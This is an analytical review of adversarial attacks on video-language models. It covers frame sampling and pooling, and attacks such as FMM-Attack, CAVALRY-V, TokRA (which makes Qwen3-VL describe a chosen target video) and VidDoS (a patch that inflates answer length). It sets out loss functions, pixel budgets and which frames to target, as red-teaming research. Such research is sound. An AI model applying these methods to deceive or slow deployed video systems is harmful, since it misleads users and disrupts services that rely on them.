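A video-language model first discards most of the video's frames, because encoding them all would take too much computation. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of sampler. A uniform sampler takes frames at fixed intervals, a semantic sampler drops frames that look like their neighbours, and a prompt-guided sampler scores frames against the user's question and keeps the best matches. Many models take 32 frames, but Video-LLaMA (2023) takes at most eight and Qwen3-VL can take up to 2,048.

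The encoder then cuts each frame into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. In its attention layers, every token collects information from others:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here v<sub>j</sub> is the content that token j passes on, and s<sub>ij</sub> is a score, computed from both tokens, for how relevant j is to i. In a per-frame encoder, the sum covers only patches of the same frame, so frames don't mix. In a spatio-temporal encoder, it also covers patches of other frames.

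Most models then compress the tokens, for example by averaging them, as Video-ChatGPT does. One common scheme averages each patch position over all frames and, separately, each frame over all its patches. With eight frames of 256 patches, this reduces 2,048 tokens to 256 + 8 = 264. One altered frame contributes an eighth of each of the 256 position averages and all of one of the eight frame averages.

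Qwen3-VL compresses less. It groups consecutive sampled frames into pairs and merges each 2×2 block of neighbouring patches into one token (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026, *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*). The language model receives each pair as four token sequences, one at the input layer and three added at early layers.

The language model receives the visual tokens and the question, then generates its answer one token at a time. In the usual design, each token can draw on all earlier tokens but no later ones.

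### Earlier mechanisms in the new models

The one-frame attacks on I3D and SlowFast worked so well partly because those networks drew most of their information from a few frames. A video-language model that reads eight frames also relies on a few frames, but its sampler drops the rest before they reach the network. A skipped frame has no influence, like frame 32 in I3D. Denser sampling reduces the attacker's advantage. At two frames per second, Qwen3-VL reads a ten-second video as 20 frames in ten pairs, so one altered frame affects a tenth of the visual tokens.

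Changes can still spread between frames, and attention sets no limit on the distance. It also gives the attacker an opening that plain averaging doesn't. Suppose a token attends to eight frames with equal scores, so that each has a weight of 1/8. If a perturbation raises the altered frame's score by 2, its weight becomes

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+7} \approx 0.51$$

The altered frame now makes up half of the result, and the other seven frames together make up the other half. It is still an open question how far a faint perturbation can raise such a score in a trained model.

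Inside the language model, altering a frame can affect only how the model processes that frame and the frames and text that follow, as in a recurrent network. An early frame can therefore influence more of the video than a late one. This might make early frames the better targets, as in the CNN-plus-RNN networks, but no published test compares frame positions.

The regular pattern of weak frames caused by strides should disappear, though a trace could remain in models that read frames in pairs. If the layer that merges each pair gives one frame larger weights, every second sampled frame would be weaker than its neighbour. Exact alignment also matters less with a per-frame encoder, because an altered frame produces the same features wherever it falls in the sequence. Shuffling the frames protected I3D against ordinary attacks, but it would not change the result if the model encodes each frame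 separately and then averages over frames.

### Attacks on video transformers

No study seems to have tested a one-frame attack on a video transformer. The published attacks on these models alter every frame, and they mainly show that perturbations made for convolutional networks transfer poorly to transformers.

*ReToMe-VA* (2024) includes a large transfer comparison. The temporal-translation attack, which averages gradients over shifted copies of the clip, fooled the 3D network it was computed on 99% of the time. On eight other models the fooling rates were:

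| Network | Type | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| TPN-50 | Convolutional | 96.5% |
| Slow-101 | Convolutional | 74.0% |
| TPN-101 | Convolutional | 72.0% |
| R(2+1)D-50 | Convolutional | 66.25% |
| Video Swin | Transformer | 10.75% |
| TimeSformer | Transformer | 6.75% |
| VTN | Transformer | 5.5% |
| Motionformer | Transformer | 3.5% |

Attackers who know a transformer's weights can still fool it. The tAdv attack, computed on TimeSformer, fooled that model on 95% of videos. Recolouring also transferred better than noise in the same comparison. cAdv, which changes an image's colours, fooled the four transformers on 21.5% to 44.25% of videos, about as often as it fooled the four convolutional networks in the table. cAdv's changes are not limited to a small pixel budget, so these results don't show whether a faint flicker would transfer.

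The gap also appears when the source model is a transformer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability using Dynamic Cues* (2023) reports attacks computed on a small image transformer with one gradient-sign step and a budget of at most 16. The target models read eight frames. On UCF101, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 75.1% for TimeSformer and from 79.9% to 25.7% for a 3D ResNet. Adding components that learn from motion to the image model strengthened the attack, lowering TimeSformer's accuracy to 64.5%.

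A defence can also target attention over time. In *Can't Fool Me*, Choudhary, Goyal and Sahu (2021) regularised this attention when training a transformer on YouTube-8M, a large collection of labelled videos. On attacked examples, their model had a global average precision (a measure of how well it ranks labels) of 91%, against 72.9% for the ordinary transformer. They did not report an attack limited to one or a few frames, where keeping attention spread over the clip might help most.

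### The chance that the model reads an altered frame

Take a ten-second video of 300 frames and a model that reads eight of them at random. An attacker who alters one frame has an 8/300 chance, or 2.7%, that the model reads it. With 32 frames, the chance is 10.7%. Altering more frames helps slowly:

| Frames altered out of 300 | Chance that the model reads at least one | Average number read, out of 8 |
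|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.27 |
| 30 | 57% | 0.8 |
| 60 | 84% | 1.6 |
| 300 | 100% | 8 |

An attacker who knows the sampling schedule doesn't have to rely on chance and can alter a frame that the model is certain to sample. That frame supplies an eighth of the visual input. An attacker who knows only that the model takes eight evenly spaced frames, but not where the first one falls, can alter 38 consecutive frames, or 13% of the video. The samples lie 37.5 frames apart, so at least one must fall in that run.

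By the same arithmetic, temporal sparsity, the usual score for sparse attacks, can be misleading here. A perturbation on eight of 300 frames has a sparsity of 97.3%, but if those are the eight frames the model samples, the attacker has altered every frame of the model's input.

### FMM-Attack

Li and colleagues released FMM-Attack in March 2024 as the first attack designed for video-language models. It assumes full access to the model. The attacker computes the optical flow between neighbouring frames, allows changes only in the K frames with the most motion, and then minimises

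$$\lambda_1\|M\cdot E\|_{2,1} - \lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{video}} - \lambda_3\,\ell_{\text{LLM}}$$

The mask M and the ℓ2,1 penalty come from the 2018 sparse attack. Since the mask already fixes the frames, the penalty mostly limits the size of the changes inside them. The two losses are new. ℓ<sub>video</sub> is the mean squared difference between the encoder's features for the altered video and for the original, and ℓ<sub>LLM</sub> is the same difference for the language model's internal values just before its final layer. Both losses compare the model's own values for the two videos, so the attacker doesn't need the right answer to any question. The weights were 2, 1 and 3, and the optimiser took 1,000 steps with a pixel budget of 16.

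A targeted version pulls both sets of features towards those of a different video. Li and colleagues illustrate it with one example and give no success rate.

They tested two models, Video-ChatGPT and VideoChat, and asked GPT-4 to judge the answers. These are the shares of answers it marked correct when the attack could alter every frame:

| Input | Video-ChatGPT, ActivityNet | Video-ChatGPT, MSVD-QA | VideoChat, ActivityNet | VideoChat, MSVD-QA |
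|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original video | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Random noise | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| White video | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Black video | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| FMM-Attack | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The black video is the most useful row for judging the attack. Video-ChatGPT answers 17% of the ActivityNet questions correctly on a black video, presumably by guessing from the wording. The attack lowers accuracy from 33% to 13%, and most of that drop is what one would expect if the perturbation hid the video from the model. This is still a strong result, because the attack changes the average pixel value by 8, while blacking out the video changes it by about 100.

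The remaining four points may be due to chance, because the test sets seem small. The ActivityNet accuracies look like shares of about 100 questions, and all 20 accuracies reported for MSVD-QA under GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 questions. If so, the gap between the black video and the attack on Video-ChatGPT is four questions on one dataset and three on the other.

Under attack, Video-ChatGPT answered some questions with garbled text, such as a long run of sixes. All-black and all-white videos did not cause this, so the attack sometimes does more than hide the video. Li and colleagues found that the loss on video features produced garbled text more often than the loss on the language model.

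For the few-frame test, they compared three ways of choosing frames on ActivityNet. The values are GPT-4's average scores for Video-ChatGPT's answers, and a lower score means a stronger attack. Answers about the original videos averaged 2.10.

| Frames altered | Consecutive frames | Random frames | Frames with most motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| 60% | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.33 |
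| 40% | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.61 |
| 20% | 1.99 | 1.58 | 1.54 |

Altering the 20% of frames with the most motion lowers the score from 2.10 to 1.54, less than half of the fall to 0.88 when every frame is altered. Choosing frames by motion, the step that gives the attack its name (the F stands for "flow-based"), has little advantage over choosing them at random. The scores differ by only 0.01 to 0.04 in every row.

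Even the modest effect at 20% is uncertain. With random frames, altering 20% seems to do slightly more damage than altering 40%, which makes little sense unless the judge's scores are noisy. GPT-3.5's scores reverse the order, at 2.78 for 20% and 2.63 for 40%. A separate measure of how close the answers are in meaning to the correct ones fell only from 0.7817 to 0.7813 when 20% of frames were altered at random. The paper's introduction and conclusion claim success on "less than 20%" of frames, but 20% is the smallest share in this comparison.

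### Counting the altered frames that the model reads

*Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a few-frame test on a video-language model. The researchers re-ran FMM-Attack on Video-LLaMA, varying the share of altered frames, and counted how many of the eight frames the model read were altered. An attack succeeded if the model answered a question correctly on the original video but incorrectly on the altered one, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

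That success rate can be well above zero even when a perturbation doesn't reduce accuracy. When Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on other models and tested them on Video-LLaMA, several barely changed its accuracy (54.08% in one case, against 53.81% on clean video) but still had success rates of about 21%. Some right answers became wrong, and about as many wrong ones became right. Either small harmless changes to the input or randomness in how the model writes its answers could cause this. The last column below subtracts 21 percentage points from each rate.

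| Frames altered in the video | Altered frames read, out of 8 | Expected from random selection | Success rate | Above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | 0.8 | 23.12% | 2 points |
| 30% | 2.67 | 2.4 | 28.45% | 7 points |
| 50% | 4.02 | 4.0 | 34.31% | 13 points |
| 70% | 5.87 | 5.6 | 41.02% | 20 points |
| 90% | 7.36 | 7.2 | 58.37% | 37 points |
| 100% | 8.00 | 8.0 | 64.14% | 43 points |

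Altering between one and two of the eight frames has almost no effect. If each altered frame contributed equally, 1.35 of them would give about seven points above the floor, but the observed gain is two. Most of the damage comes as the last clean frames are altered, probably because MSVD-QA questions are about things such as what a man is doing, which any one clean frame may show.

The middle columns also show why choosing frames by motion helps so little. The model samples about as many altered frames as it would if they had been chosen at random, so the frames with the most motion are no more likely than others to be sampled. Huang and colleagues give the same explanation and conclude that an attack should cover every frame the model samples.

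This few-frame effect is much weaker than the one Hwang and colleagues found by altering a single frame on I3D. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the type of model. Hwang and colleagues altered the frame they found most vulnerable and optimised directly for a wrong label, whereas FMM-Attack chose frames by motion and only pushed features away from their original values. A fair comparison would fix the sampling schedule, attack each of the eight frames in turn using the model's own gradients, and subtract the rate at which answers change between two runs on the same clean video. Nobody appears to have published this test.

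### Covering every frame

Later attacks mostly gave up on sparsity, because an attacker who doesn't know which frames the model will sample can't rely on perturbing only a few. Huang and colleagues' attack, I2V-MLLM, divides the video into short segments, computes noise for the first frame of each (30% of all frames), and copies that noise to the rest of the segment. It computes the noise on BLIP-2, an image-language model, so it needs no access to the video models.

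Copying the noise raised the attack's average success rate across four video-language models from 32.65% to 57.98% of questions. More elaborate ways of spreading the noise, such as moving it along with objects, did worse than plain copying. But copying alone isn't enough when a perturbation transfers poorly to other models. When Huang and colleagues copied the noise of FMM-Attack in the same way, its average success rate rose only from 17.31% to 20.60%.

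Published results differ on how well FMM-Attack transfers to models other than the one it was computed on. Li and colleagues report that videos made for Video-ChatGPT cut VideoChat's accuracy on ActivityNet from 28% to 10%. Huang and colleagues computed their version on Video-LLaMA, and VideoChat's accuracy on MSVD-QA stayed at 60%. Li and colleagues altered every frame, while Huang and colleagues altered 30% of them, which probably explains part of the difference.

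*FeatureFool* (2025) describes an attack that still uses a key frame, but only to generate the perturbation. The attacker finds the frame with the most motion in a separate video, derives one perturbation from a network's response to it, and adds that perturbation to every frame of the target video. Because every frame is perturbed, the attacker doesn't need to know how the target model samples frames.

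Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CAVALRY-V*, also alter every frame for this reason. They trained a generator network that produces the noise in one pass, which makes the attack practical for videos several minutes long. Training began with a very large collection of captioned images and ended with videos. The generator learned to lower the probability of the correct answer in a small video-language model, InternVL2.5-1B, and to push the visual features away from their original values. They then tested the noise, with a budget of 16, on seven larger models that the generator had never seen:

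| Model | Clean video | Strongest earlier attack | CAVALRY-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.72 | 1.63 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Aria | 1.60 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 1.58 | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.88 | 1.71 | 1.70 |

*Scores on the MMBench-Video benchmark; a lower score means a stronger attack.*

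The scores fall by 6% to 14%. The "22.8% average improvement" in the abstract is relative to the fall under the best earlier attack, and is not a 22.8% loss of performance. The comparison includes no black video, so it is unclear how much of each score the models could get without seeing anything. In one of the paper's examples, the attacked model still explained non-Newtonian fluids correctly because it could answer from general knowledge.

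*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) describes an attack on selected frames of driving videos. The attack picks the 60 frames that best match a set of captions, changes the objects in them, then alters the regions that differ between neighbouring frames to disrupt continuity over time. The perturbations were generated using other models and transferred to three video-language models. On 800 videos from the BDD100K dataset, the reported success rates were 71% for Video-LLaVA, 84.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and 46.2% for Dolphins, a model specialised for driving.

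These rates are hard to interpret because an attack counts as successful when fewer than half of the distinct words in the answers before and after it appear in both. Two ten-word sentences with six words in common have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43, so a paraphrase would count as a success. Bin Jahlan and colleagues asked each model about the clean video only once, so they could not measure how often two answers to the same video differ this much. Their second dataset, nuScenes, has scenes of only about 40 frames. If they kept the setting of 60, they selected every frame, which would fit with the higher rates of 83% and 96.5% for the first two models.

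Cao and colleagues found that when a system chooses frames by their relevance to the question, an attacker can also target the selection step and so influence which frames the model processes.

### Attackers who know the sampling schedule

The other way round the sampling problem is to assume that the attacker knows the schedule. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar do this in an attack on Qwen3-VL called TokRA, which makes the model describe a different video of the attacker's choice. It matches the altered video's tokens to those of the target video, position by position:

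$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{s=1}^{4}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\bigl(f_s^{(i)}(X+E),\,f_s^{(i)}(X_{\text{target}})\bigr)$$

Here f<sub>s</sub><sup>(i)</sup> is token i in sequence s, and the sum covers all four sequences that reach the language model. The attack alters only the frames that the sampler will select. A model that samples a 30-frame-per-second video at two frames per second uses one frame in 15, so 93% of the frames stay unaltered. If the model runs at a different sampling rate, it selects unaltered frames and the attack fails.

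The attack needs very little change per pixel. At the smallest budget, which allows each pixel value to change by at most 1 out of 255, it fully succeeded on 35.9% of the video pairs, meaning that the model named the target's main object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original one was. On still images, a comparable rate (38.2%) took a budget of 4. The model confirmed the target's presence in 70.3% of the video pairs at the same smallest budget, so in about a third of all pairs the target appeared without fully replacing the original.

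Zhang and colleagues call one form of this partial result *semantic fusion*. In a still-image example, the model described the tabby cat from the target image lying on the sunlit stone steps of the original photograph. This matters for few-frame attacks because a classifier must output one label, so the altered frame has to outweigh all the clean ones, whereas a language model can describe both. An attacker who alters one sampled frame might therefore add an object or event to the description without removing anything, and a test that counts only wrong answers would miss it.

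A change of one step per pixel is fragile, and Zhang and colleagues don't require their perturbations to survive compression or rescaling. Their result measures how sensitive the model is when the attacker controls its exact input, and someone who uploads a video to a website has far less control than that.

### A visible patch in every frame

*VidDoS*, released in March 2026, describes an attack with a different goal, which is to make the model write very long answers. This wastes computing time and delays a system that needs a quick decision. The attacker optimises one small square patch in advance and pastes it into the same corner of every frame. On questions about driving videos that Qwen3-VL normally answered in two tokens, the patch raised the average answer length to 395 tokens and the time per answer from 0.16 seconds to about 15.6 seconds.

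The case for a patch rests on the claim that sampling and pooling dilute faint noise, particularly noise in single frames, but the experiments support only part of this. In one comparison, noise with a limited budget left the answers at two tokens, while a pasted patch raised them to about 173. However, the attack always covers every frame, so the experiments don't test how much pooling weakens a change to a single frame. TokRA also shows that Qwen3-VL can respond strongly to extremely faint noise. The results probably differ because TokRA optimises new noise for each video using that video's content, while the *VidDoS* perturbation has to work on videos the attacker has never seen. Universal one-frame perturbations needed larger budgets on I3D and SlowFast for the same reason.

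The patch attack was stronger when the model read fewer frames. Answers grew from about 173 tokens with 16 frames to 371 with eight. The patch takes up the same share of the picture in both cases, so its size can't explain the difference. *VidDoS* attributes the stronger effect to the model relying more on the patch when it has less other information. If so, sampling fewer frames would also put the defender at a disadvantage.
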